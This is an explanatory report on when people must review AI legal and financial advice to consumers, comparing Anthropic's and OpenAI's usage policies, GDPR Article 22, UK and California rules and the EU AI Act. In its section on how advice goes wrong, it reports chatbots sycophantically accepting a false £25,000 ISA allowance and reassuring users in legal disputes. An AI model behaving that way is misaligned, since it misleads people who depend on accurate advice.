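# Human review of AI services that give consumers legal and financial advice

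## The services and the points at which a person can step in

Generative AI services answer questions typed in ordinary language. People now ask them legal and financial questions, such as whether a landlord can keep a deposit, what to claim on a tax return, or where to put a lump sum. Some of these services only explain. Others recommend a course of action, write a letter or fill in a form, and a few also send the document. Human review means that a person checks, corrects or approves the output at some point between the question and its consequences. In a human-in-the-loop design, that person must approve, edit or decide before the output takes effect.

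The model developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The service provider is the company or charity that offers the service to consumers. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a bank or law firm usually builds its service on another developer's model.

Many of the people who use these services would otherwise have no adviser. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, reports in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that about 32% of adults there with a legal problem get no professional help. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Cost is a large part of the reason, and paying human reviewers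 adds some of that cost back.

### Five services

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are the most familiar of these services. Nobody at the company reads an answer before the user sees it. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, describes their survey of 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it, and 77 of those shared their conversations. They asked about deposits, dismissals and faulty goods, and wanted complaint letters and refund requests. One, chased by a bailiff for council tax on a home they had left months before, wanted a script for the phone call. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for a version in "normal person language".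 Some who already had a solicitor used the chatbot to check whether the solicitor's conduct was reasonable.

Garfield.Law is a law firm run on AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in 2025 to help small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The software takes each step only after the client approves it, and it cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a freelance consultant won £7,000 in unpaid fees after a three-hour hearing. According to Legal Cheek, the software handled document disclosure, witness statements and trial preparation, a human barrister presented the case, and the client paid about £400. A single successful case does not show how often the arrangement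 fails.

Automated legal services can reach conclusions without generative AI. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes LawFairy, which encodes UK immigration law as fixed decision pathways, charges £149 for an assessment and lets the client decide whether to pay a solicitor as well. The firm says its first successful client came to it because a human adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right category, and a solicitor then found further unresolved issues before the application was submitted.

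A tax-filing assistant collects income records and receipts, suggests deductions, fills in the return and submits it once the taxpayer has signed. An assistant in a bank's app may explain an account feature or help a customer build a budget. Mills also describes agents that switch a customer's savings account while the customer authorises each step. Consumers don't interact with an adviser's drafting tool. It summarises the fact-find (the adviser's record of a client's circumstances) or drafts the suitability letter, which explains why a product fits that client, and the adviser decides what to send.

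### Information, advice, documents, actions and decisions

For review, a service's output matters more than its label. General information, such as an account of how deposit protection works, is the same for everyone who asks. Tailored advice applies the rules to one person, for example by telling a tenant to dispute a cleaning charge but accept the charge for a broken door. The law treats the two differently, as the next section explains. A drafted document puts advice into a form that a landlord, court or tax office will read. An action taken for the consumer, such as filing a claim or moving savings, changes their position without their having to do anything more.

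A decision about the consumer, such as a refusal of credit, is different again because a lender or insurer makes it for its own purposes. Many such decisions were automated long before generative AI, and Mills points out that adding AI to an automated loan assessment does not change the human role.

A conversation can move from information to advice in two messages. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults in April 2026. Among those using AI for personal finance tasks, 72% had it summarise or explain information, and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, based on details they supplied. By that measure, most of these users already want something close to tailored advice, often from tools not set up to give it.

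### One query from question to outcome

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes a message from a tenant: "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit […] What do i do?" Suppose the tenant had sent it to a service that can also write and deliver letters.

The first step is to gather the facts that the right answer depends on but the message leaves out: which part of the UK the home is in, when the tenancy ended, what the check-in inventory recorded, and whether the landlord ever placed the deposit in a protection scheme. The last fact matters because, under the Housing Act 2004, a tenant in England can claim a penalty of up to three times the deposit from a landlord who did not protect it. The tenant can volunteer these facts, or a caseworker can ask for them.

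Next the model drafts an explanation and perhaps a letter to the landlord. A professional can work on the draft at this stage, as a financial adviser does with a suitability letter. The next stage is release, just before the tenant sees the answer. Under full review, a qualified person checks every answer at this point. Under routed review, a person checks only the answers flagged as risky or uncertain. The reviewer may be a solicitor, a housing adviser, or a less qualified checker who passes hard cases to a supervisor. After release, someone would have to find the tenant again to correct the answer.

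The action here is sending the letter. The tenant usually approves this step, and people care a good deal about that approval. For *AI in Legal Services*, research for the Legal Services Board, Keating and Gosling (2026) gave 1,000 people a scenario in which an AI assistant notices that a delivery driver's landlord has proposed an illegal rent increase. When asked what the assistant should be expected to do, 57% chose warning the driver and showing him a draft letter, while 18% expected it to send the letter itself. In the scenario, the assistant sends the letter and the landlord backs down, but participants remained uneasy that nobody had asked the driver first.

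Weeks later, an auditor may read the exchange as part of a sampled review, in which people check a random or risk-weighted share of answers, usually after delivery. The auditor might work for the service provider, an outside firm or a regulator. An audit can expose a fault that affects hundreds of tenants and lead to its repair, but this may come too late for this tenant. The last point at which a person can step in is a complaint, which a complaints handler, an ombudsman or a court may consider. This depends on the tenant noticing that something went wrong and having some means of redress (correction or compensation).

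### The five human roles in the Mills Review

Mills arranges the possible roles for a person along a spectrum of autonomy, adapted from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on AI agents. Systems further along the spectrum do more before anyone has to act.

| Human role | Division of work | Example for a consumer | Example inside a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the task and calls on AI for help | AI summarises product terms | An adviser has AI draft a suitability letter |
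| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings products as the user refines the request | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case file |
| Consultant | AI leads and recommends; the person guides and decides | AI builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | AI compares products across the market; an adviser signs off |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts an action; the person authorises key steps | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | AI drafts a suspicious activity report; an analyst approves the filing |
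| Observer | AI acts within preset limits; the person monitors | AI executes approved actions and logs them | AI resolves customer service cases; staff review quality and complaints |

The label "consultant" is confusing because the system consults the human, but the scale is still useful for showing how the risks change from one role to the next. For an operator, the main risks are inaccuracy and misplaced reliance. A consultant may rely too heavily on the system's recommendation or not challenge it enough. An approver depends on permissions and safeguards set in advance. When a person only observes, consent and redress are the hard problems. Mills does not expect every service to move all the way along the scale. Routine, reversible tasks are the most likely to run without a person, while high-value ones will need stronger controls.

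The spectrum measures how much the software does alone but not how much the person knows, which is a serious gap when the service gives advice. A tenant who reads a chatbot's answer and writes to the landlord unaided is an operator, at the cautious end of the scale, even though nobody qualified has looked at the answer. An approver might be a compliance analyst with the full file open or a customer tapping a button on a phone. Mills makes a related point, warning that firms must do more than say a person remains "in the loop". They must settle what that person should do, what information they receive and when they can intervene. From here on, "meaningful review" means review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the result.

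### How advice goes wrong

A material error is a mistake or omission that could cause the consumer to lose money or a legal right. The most obvious kind is a false statement, such as an invented court case or a wrong figure. A statement may also be out of date, or true only somewhere else. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, found that ChatGPT quoted a rate for a Marcus savings account that had since dropped to 3.75%. Six chatbots that Which? tested in 2025 did not make clear that some legal and financial rules differ between parts of the UK, according to UKTN's *Consumer group warns against trusting AI financial advice* (2025).

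Other errors are omissions. An answer can describe a tenant's rights perfectly but leave out the deadline for using them, and missing that deadline may end even a strong claim. Or the service may not ask about a fact that decides the case, such as whether the landlord protected the deposit. These omissions are hard to spot because the text reads well and contains nothing false. A reviewer who sees only the finished answer has little chance of noticing a missing fact. A reviewer who sees the whole conversation has a better chance, and a caseworker who can question the tenant has the best chance.

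Chatbots can also go along with a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy. In November 2025 Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance, the amount a person may put into tax-free individual savings accounts each year, is £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out the error. Yet in the savings test above, which asked where to put £25,000, ChatGPT suggested putting £20,000 in an ISA and the rest elsewhere. The two tests differed in more than the wording, but the contrast suggests that the false premise caused ChatGPT's error, rather than a lack of information about the limit. The November test is good evidence that this kind of error occurs, but developers have since replaced the models tested, so it is poor evidence of how common the error is now.

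Legal disputes encourage this failure because the people in them want to hear that they are right. One participant in the JUSTICE study described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed. Other participants were frightened and wanted reassurance. The study cites evidence that training chatbots to be warm and validating makes them more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

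### How many people use these services, and how far they trust them

Using AI for money matters is common, but most people don't do it. In the FCA survey, 67% of adults used AI for some purpose, and 16% of those who manage any personal finances used it for at least one such task. Use was higher for matters that people have traditionally taken to an expert. About a third of those shopping for pensions or investments used AI, as did nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice. In an earlier survey, reported in Which?'s *Can you trust AI*, one in six AI users in September 2025 always or often relied on it for financial advice, and just over one in ten did so for legal advice.

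In the FCA survey, 75% of people who had used AI trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information. Among all adults, 26% considered tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice. Younger investors are more confident. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools and 38% thought it fine to invest based on AI output alone, although 73% knew that it can be inaccurate.

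People are less willing to use AI that does more on their behalf. In the FCA survey, 36% of adults said they would use a tool that reviews their finances and makes recommendations, 30% would use one that acts with their permission each time, and 20% would use one that acts alone within preset goals.

Of people who used AI while shopping for a product, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources, and 13% to 21% said they spoke to a real person. Comparing sources will reveal an out-of-date savings rate, but it is much less likely to reveal that a relevant question was never asked.

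The Legal Services Board reports that 70% of people expect AI to make legal services easier to use, 66% more accessible and 64% more affordable. In the underlying research by Keating and Gosling, 58% also expected more accurate advice. But participants insisted on some human oversight, and many doubted that they could find and fix an error themselves. In the workshops, they raised invented answers and sycophancy unprompted, but rarely mentioned outdated law or law from the wrong country until the researchers did. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on consumers to catch those errors.

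### A worked example

Later sections use one invented service to compare designs for review. It gives 10,000 answers a week, of which 300 contain a material error, and each of those errors costs the consumer $400 on average. Reviewing an answer takes six minutes and costs $5, or $50 an hour. Reviewers detect 70% of the material errors they see (the catch rate) and wrongly reject or change 5% of the correct answers (the false alarm rate).

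These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Without review, errors cost consumers 300 × $400 = $120,000 a week, or an average of $12 per answer.

Two simplifications make these figures look better than they should. An average loss of $400 can combine many trivial losses with a few ruinous ones, such as a lost home. A single catch rate also ignores differences between errors. A reviewer who knows the rules will spot an incorrect ISA allowance of £25,000 far more easily than advice that overlooks a landlord's failure to protect a deposit.

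## Rules on which outputs need human review

Model developers and governments both make rules about when a person must check an AI service's output. Developers put theirs in the terms of use for their models, and those terms address advice directly. Public law on human review mostly covers decisions about people, such as a refusal of credit, and governments regulate advice in other ways. When a tenant asks a general-purpose chatbot a question, almost nothing in either set of rules requires a person to read the answer before the tenant sees it.

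### Anthropic's rule for high-risk recommendations

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, binds everyone who sends inputs to the company's Claude models, from individuals using the Claude app to businesses that build services on the models. It requires human review of a list of "High-risk AI Recommendations". A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it as advice, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The rule therefore requires full review of listed outputs. Sampling answers after delivery does not satisfy it, and routing satisfies it only if every listed output goes to a person.

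The legal entry on the list covers advice about one person's rights, obligations or liability, advice on what to do in a specific matter, and documents for that person to sign or file. The finance entry covers personalised recommendations about particular investment products, advice on someone's own taxes, and the preparation of a tax return. The credit entry covers approving or refusing a loan, setting its terms, and producing a credit score for those purposes. The insurance entry covers underwriting, pricing, claims and cancellations. Other entries include eviction, public benefits and immigration status.

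The credit and insurance entries cover decisions by lenders and insurers, not advice to customers. No entry clearly covers advice on which mortgage, car insurance policy or savings account to choose, although a poor mortgage can cost far more than a missed tax deduction. Debt advice probably counts as legal advice when it concerns what someone owes and what a creditor can do about it, but help with a repayment budget probably does not.

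A person is qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. Who qualifies therefore varies by place. An experienced housing adviser at an English charity can qualify without being a solicitor, because anyone in England may give most kinds of legal advice. In most US states, the same adviser would usually need a law licence. The policy uses the word "meaningfully" without specifying how long a review should take, what the reviewer must see or what record to keep.

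Anyone who receives advice based on a high-risk recommendation, or is the subject of a decision based on one, must also be clearly told that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but need not be told which model was used. A separate rule requires every consumer-facing chatbot, whatever its subject, to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface.

### What the policy leaves out

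Anthropic excludes general information, such as an explanation of a law or of how investing works, as long as the service does not apply it to the individual's circumstances. It also excludes help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given. The JUSTICE participant who pasted in a lawyer's email and asked for a plainer version would fall under this second exclusion, unless the chatbot added its own recommendation.

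The rule does not cover internal drafting, research or analysis unless it is the final recommendation sent out. Under this policy, a solicitor who has Claude summarise a tenancy agreement and then writes the advice herself does not have to make a disclosure. She must make one if she sends Claude's draft as the letter. The policy does not settle whether she must do so if she rewrites half of the draft.

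The policy also excludes from review outputs that carry out a decision a person has already made, or that apply a fixed rule or formula without the model exercising judgement about the individual. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but a formula with an outdated tax threshold repeats the same error for everyone, and under the exclusion no reviewer has to check the results. Someone has to test the formula before release, but the policy does not require this.

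Finally, some decisions need no prior review if they are wholly favourable to the individual and the law permits it: paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a healthcare programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced payment or an approval with conditions does not count as wholly favourable. Loan approvals are not exempt. The policy gives no reason, but a loan that the borrower cannot afford does harm. The same caution might apply to benefits. In the UK, the government can recover an overpayment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, even when it made the mistake, so a claimant may later have to repay money from an award that looked wholly favourable.

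### How the rule has changed since 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) was shorter and in some ways stricter. A business using Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional in the field review any content before consumers received it. Read literally, this requirement covered even general explanations. The policy also banned automated decisions about an individual's creditworthiness or eligibility for financial products.

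Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced that ban with permission subject to review and put loan approvals on a new high-risk list. It required review for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals, and "strongly encouraged" it for other content. The list was loosely worded and included "legal interpretation" and automatically generated journalism. The company narrowed the rule again in August 2025, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses.

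In March 2026, the policy still required the reviewer to be "a qualified professional in that field", according to ConductAtlas' archived record of its wording, *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. The November 2026 text instead requires "a qualified person" and accepts experience in place of credentials, except where the law requires a licence. Journalism is no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

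According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. The changes on consumer advice go further. The list of what needs review is now precise enough for a service provider to check an output against it, and the policy now states that the reviewer must have power to change the result, which earlier versions only implied. The 2023 and 2024 policies made the business responsible for the accuracy of what it delivered, whereas the current one makes the qualified person responsible. That person may be an employee hired to check 80 answers a day. The policy cannot by itself determine whom a court would hold liable, which a later section discusses.

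### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, deal with the same ground in two short clauses, one about advice and one about actions.

OpenAI's policy bars customers from making AI tools for other people that give "tailored advice that requires a license", unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". It also forbids any suggestion that the AI itself holds professional credentials. Whether a tool needs a professional's involvement therefore depends on which advice requires a licence under local law. In England and Wales, only authorised people may carry out a handful of legal activities, including conducting litigation, and immigration advice is regulated separately, but anyone may give most other legal advice. Anyone in the UK may give tax advice. US federal law lets people without a professional licence prepare tax returns for pay,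 although a few states impose their own requirements. A British tax chatbot built on an OpenAI model could thus fall outside this clause, while the same chatbot built on Claude would need a qualified person to approve every recommendation.

OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". It could mean that a lawyer approves each letter, or that a lawyer designs the questions, approves the templates and audits a sample each week. Anthropic's wording would not allow the second arrangement for listed outputs. Named solicitors at the debt-recovery firm Garfield.Law are responsible for everything its software produces, so the firm would have a good argument that they are appropriately involved even in a letter that none of them has read.

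The second clause prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI includes in this category decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas such as housing, credit, insurance, law, migration and government services. Filing a court document or moving someone's savings could qualify. The clause does not require the reviewer to be qualified or exclude the consumer from that role, so a taxpayer who reads a return and presses "submit" may well satisfy it. Under Anthropic's rule, the taxpayer's approval could not replace review by a qualified person, because the risk is that the taxpayer cannot tell whether the return is right.

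This wording is recent. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson on the October 2025 version, quotes a broader prohibition on any "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with law and medicine as examples. The new text is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others. OpenAI can also grant approved partners exceptions to its restrictions case by case.

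### The developers' own chatbots

The October 2025 wording led to claims on social media that ChatGPT would no longer give legal or medical advice, which OpenAI denied. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, said ChatGPT was never a replacement for expert advice but could still help people understand legal and medical matters. The current clause makes an ordinary user's position clearer, because a tenant asking about her own deposit is not building a tool for anyone. The policies govern customers' use of OpenAI's services and do not require OpenAI itself to bring in a lawyer, even though the clause on its face describes ChatGPT, a tool offered to others that gives tailored advice.

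Anthropic's text is less clear on this point. Its "users" include individuals with the Claude app, and the high-risk requirements apply to anyone who uses the products to make a listed recommendation. On one reading, a taxpayer who asks Claude what to deduct must have a qualified person check the answer before relying on it. A more natural reading is that the rule covers people who give recommendations to others. It refers to advice "delivered" to an individual and to telling that individual that AI was involved, which would be pointless if they had asked Claude themselves. On either reading, Anthropic does not have to supply a reviewer.

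People ask Claude for legal and financial advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from separate users, drawn from a million in March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found that in roughly 38,000 of the 639,000, or 6%, someone asked what they themselves should do. Personal finance accounted for 11% of these, or some 4,000 conversations, and people also raised immigration and credit card debt. Because the classifier excluded requests for general information, these are close to requests for tailored advice. The study reports that in high-stakes cases Claude acknowledged its limits and recommended a human adviser, though some users had already said they were using Claude because they could not get or afford one.

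Anthropic gives consumers mixed messages about relying on Claude. In presenting the document that sets out Claude's intended character, it compares Claude to a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a lawyer and a financial advisor. But its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to rely on the service to buy or sell securities or to receive advice about financial products. They also tell users not to rely on any output without confirming it independently, which makes the consumer the reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for developers to shift liability to users.

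As a result, if a housing charity builds an assistant on Claude to advise tenants on their own cases, a qualified person must approve each answer, yet the same tenant can open the Claude app and get an answer from the same model in seconds with no reviewer. There is some case for the difference, since people are likely to trust a charity more than a general chatbot, and the charity chose to offer advice. But in the FCA survey, most people who used AI for personal finance asked it what they should do, so people already use general chatbots as advisers, without the review that the charity has to pay for.

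### How the developers enforce their rules

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn customers or limit, slow or end their access. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists the warning among the changes in the latest version, but the 2023 policy already allowed warnings. OpenAI also monitors use, can withdraw access and allows appeals.

Neither policy requires a service provider to register its reviewers, keep records of what they changed or submit to an audit. Without such evidence, a developer would struggle to detect a breach. For example, it can see a request for a letter to a landlord and the letter the model returns, but it can't see whether a solicitor then reviews the draft, because that happens in the service provider's own systems.

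OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022, developers had to submit applications for review and wait for approval before launch. In November 2022, the company dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. The new patterns of misuse that Anthropic cites as reasons for its 2026 update were in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Consumers therefore should not assume that a service has a qualified reviewer merely because its model developer requires one, though this evidence does not prove that the advice rules go unenforced.

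### UK financial advice, targeted support and guidance

Under British financial regulation, the permission a firm needs and its duties to the customer depend on whether it gives guidance or advice. Guidance gives facts or sets out options without recommending a particular product. An authorised firm generally gives regulated investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation, meaning that it recommends that someone buy, sell or hold a particular investment and either presents this as suitable for them or bases it on their circumstances. It must then find out enough about their finances, aims and tolerance for loss to judge whether the investment suits them. The test is wider for a company with no FCA authorisation, whose advice on the merits of a particular investment can count as regulated advice even if it ignores the individual's circumstances.

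Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have been able to offer targeted support on pensions and investments, a service that falls between guidance and advice. The firm defines a group of customers in advance by shared features, such as substantial cash savings and no investments, and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. A customer who matches receives it without a full individual assessment.

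None of these categories requires a person to read each output. Firms have offered automated investment advice in Britain for years, and the FCA's suitability rules hold the firm just as responsible when software makes the assessment. In targeted support, people exercise judgement mostly when designing the service, before any particular customer uses it. This suits a language model that explains a prepared suggestion, but not one that writes a new recommendation for each customer. A new recommendation about a particular fund is likely to be regulated advice. The firm then needs the fuller permission and must consider the customer's full circumstances, but it still doesn't need a person to review the recommendation.

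The investment rules also define advice more narrowly than a consumer would. Telling someone which ordinary savings account to open is not regulated investment advice. Advice on mortgages and debts requires separate permissions.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

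Advice seldom triggers Article 22. A chatbot that tells a tenant to dispute a cleaning charge has not made a decision about her, and she can ignore the advice. Unlike the developers' contracts, Article 22 does not require a review of each output. It applies only when no person takes a real part in the decision, and the organisation then needs one of the three grounds and must provide the safeguards.

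Organisations therefore have a reason to claim that a person was involved. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited when they can rely on that claim, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability, and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that its employee did.

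The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. It is less certain whether the same reasoning covers a recommendation that software gives to staff within an organisation, but it can be extended to that case. If officials or loan officers nearly always follow the output, it effectively determines the decision.

European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

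### The UK's replacement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means without first establishing one of the three grounds that Article 22 required. Tight restrictions remain on decisions that rely on specially protected data, such as health information. The organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

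The statute now defines the trigger for human review, using a test previously set out in guidance. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had described that test in its AI guidance, written for the old Article 22. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other relevant factors. They need real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the software. Routinely applying its recommendation is not enough. For a loan, the reviewer would need to see the income records and the applicant's explanation of a missed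 payment as well as the score.

### California's definition of human involvement

California has the most explicit test. Regulations under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on it by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, and the list does not include legal or tax advice.

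Technology substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business whose reviewer meets all three conditions. Otherwise, the business must give notice before use, explain the logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The test affects lending less than the list suggests, because the Act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant.

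### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to the purpose for which a company supplies a system. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or determine eligibility for public benefits. It also includes systems that help courts and similar bodies research and apply the law, but not systems that help the people who appear before them, such as an AI that drafts a tenant's defence in an eviction case.

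Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), which few other laws mention by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

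None of this requires a person to approve each output. A lender could comply by having someone monitor a stream of decisions and intervene when something looks wrong, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the individual refusals. EU legislators have agreed to postpone the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Why a token reviewer fails

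Suppose a lender's software refuses loan applications and an employee confirms each refusal. She sees the applicant's name, a score and a button to confirm. Her target is one case a minute, and she needs her manager's signature to overturn a refusal.

She would fail every part of California's test. Nobody has taught her what the score measures, she has no other information to analyse, and she cannot change the result alone. The ICO would call her use of the score routine. Under the SCHUFA ruling, her confirmation does not help the lender, because the lender draws strongly on a machine-generated score. She would not satisfy Anthropic's rule even with a finance degree, because it requires authority as well as knowledge. The only rule she might satisfy is OpenAI's clause on high-stakes actions, because it does not define "human review".

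Fixing one defect does not make the review adequate. If the lender trains the reviewer but still shows her only the score, she cannot discover that the software counted a closed debt as open. If the lender gives her the whole file but only one minute, she will not have time to read it. The laws do not set a minimum review time, but a reviewer who lacks time cannot analyse the relevant information.

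Courts have examined whether human review was more than nominal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team reviewed such cases, but the court was not persuaded that the team's role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown its members' qualifications or how they had weighed the drivers' cases. A service provider therefore needs records of what its reviewers saw and did.

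All of these tests concern the reviewer's competence, information and authority. None requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, and a reviewer who meets every test may still miss some. A later section covers the evidence on how often this happens.

### Six outputs under three rules

The table shows how the two developers' policies and the EU's Article 22 apply to six outputs, assuming a service provider delivers each one to a consumer.

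| Output | Anthropic | OpenAI | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how a tax deduction works | No review: general information | No review: not tailored | Not triggered |
| Telling a taxpayer which deduction to claim | Qualified person, before delivery | Licensed professional, only where such advice needs a licence | Not triggered: advice, not a decision |
| Drafting a tenant's defence to an eviction claim | Qualified person, before delivery | Licensed professional where the law requires a licence; human review before automated filing | Not triggered |
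| Recommending a particular mortgage | Not clearly on the list | Licensed professional where such advice needs a licence, as in the UK | Not triggered |
| Refusing a loan | Qualified person, before the refusal takes effect | Human review, with no stated qualification | Triggered if solely automated: needs a legal ground and safeguards |
| Paying an insurance claim in full | Exempt as wholly favourable, where the law permits | Human review if the payment materially affects the person | Triggered if solely automated, though it may be necessary for the contract |

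The rules agree only on the first row. For the deduction, Anthropic's rule depends on the subject of the advice and OpenAI's on whether the law restricts who may give it, so whether a human must review the advice can depend on which company's model the service provider chose. Anthropic's policy is generally stricter, but it doesn't cover the mortgage advice, while OpenAI's does because it relies on the UK's licensing rules.

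The gap between the stakes and public protection is largest for the defence to eviction. A tenant could lose their home because of a poor draft, but Article 22 does not cover it because the document is not a decision, and it is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Whether OpenAI's first clause applies depends on local law, and even in England it is not always clear how much drafting counts as the conduct of litigation. Of these rules, only Anthropic's contract clearly requires a competent person to read the draft before the tenant gets it, and the tenant is not a party to that contract.

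The rules differ on whether the insurance payment needs human review when the decision favours the consumer. Article 22 covers significant effects, good or bad. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for favourable outcomes, while Anthropic's exempts them only if the whole claim succeeds. Under Anthropic's clause, if the insurer's software approves £900 of a £1,000 claim, a qualified person must review the case before the insurer acts on it.

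## Review of every answer before the consumer sees it

Much of the public evidence on how full review works comes from advice charities, where experienced staff were checking the work of trainees and volunteers long before generative AI.

### From the first question to delivery

A caseworker or the software first collects the facts, and every later step depends on them. One example is the debt relief order, which pauses and then writes off the debts of someone with a low income and few assets. Anyone can look up the eligibility rules. At a webinar recorded in CPAG's *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector* (2026), Baljit Badesha, director of the agency Nucleus Legal Advice, said that some clients arrive having already decided on an order. The agency's advisers then have to "rewind the interview process a little bit" and ask about housing, because an order could leave the client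 homeless, depending on the tenancy, the landlord and the council's policy. A written answer that got every eligibility rule right but never mentioned housing could easily look complete.

Next the software finds sources. Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a set of approved documents and gives the model the relevant extracts along with the question. The model is then less likely to invent rules, and the reviewer has a page to check. But the documents may be out of date or incomplete, and the model can still misread the right page.

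The model then writes a draft. Nobody checks it yet, but its layout affects what a reviewer can check later. If the draft begins by listing the facts it relies on and the legal issues they raise, the reviewer can look for gaps in the list. They are much harder to see in a smooth paragraph of advice.

A reviewer who sees only the draft answer can spot a wrong figure, a misstated rule or a missing deadline, but may miss errors that depend on facts the draft leaves out. Suppose a draft tells the tenant in the deposit example to dispute the cleaning charge. An experienced housing adviser may notice that it never mentions deposit protection, but can't tell whether the tenant has already dealt with that. If the software failed to ask about something less standard, such as a flatmate who paid half the deposit, the draft would give the reviewer no sign of it. The full conversation would show what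 the software asked, but only the tenant could supply a fact that nobody mentioned.

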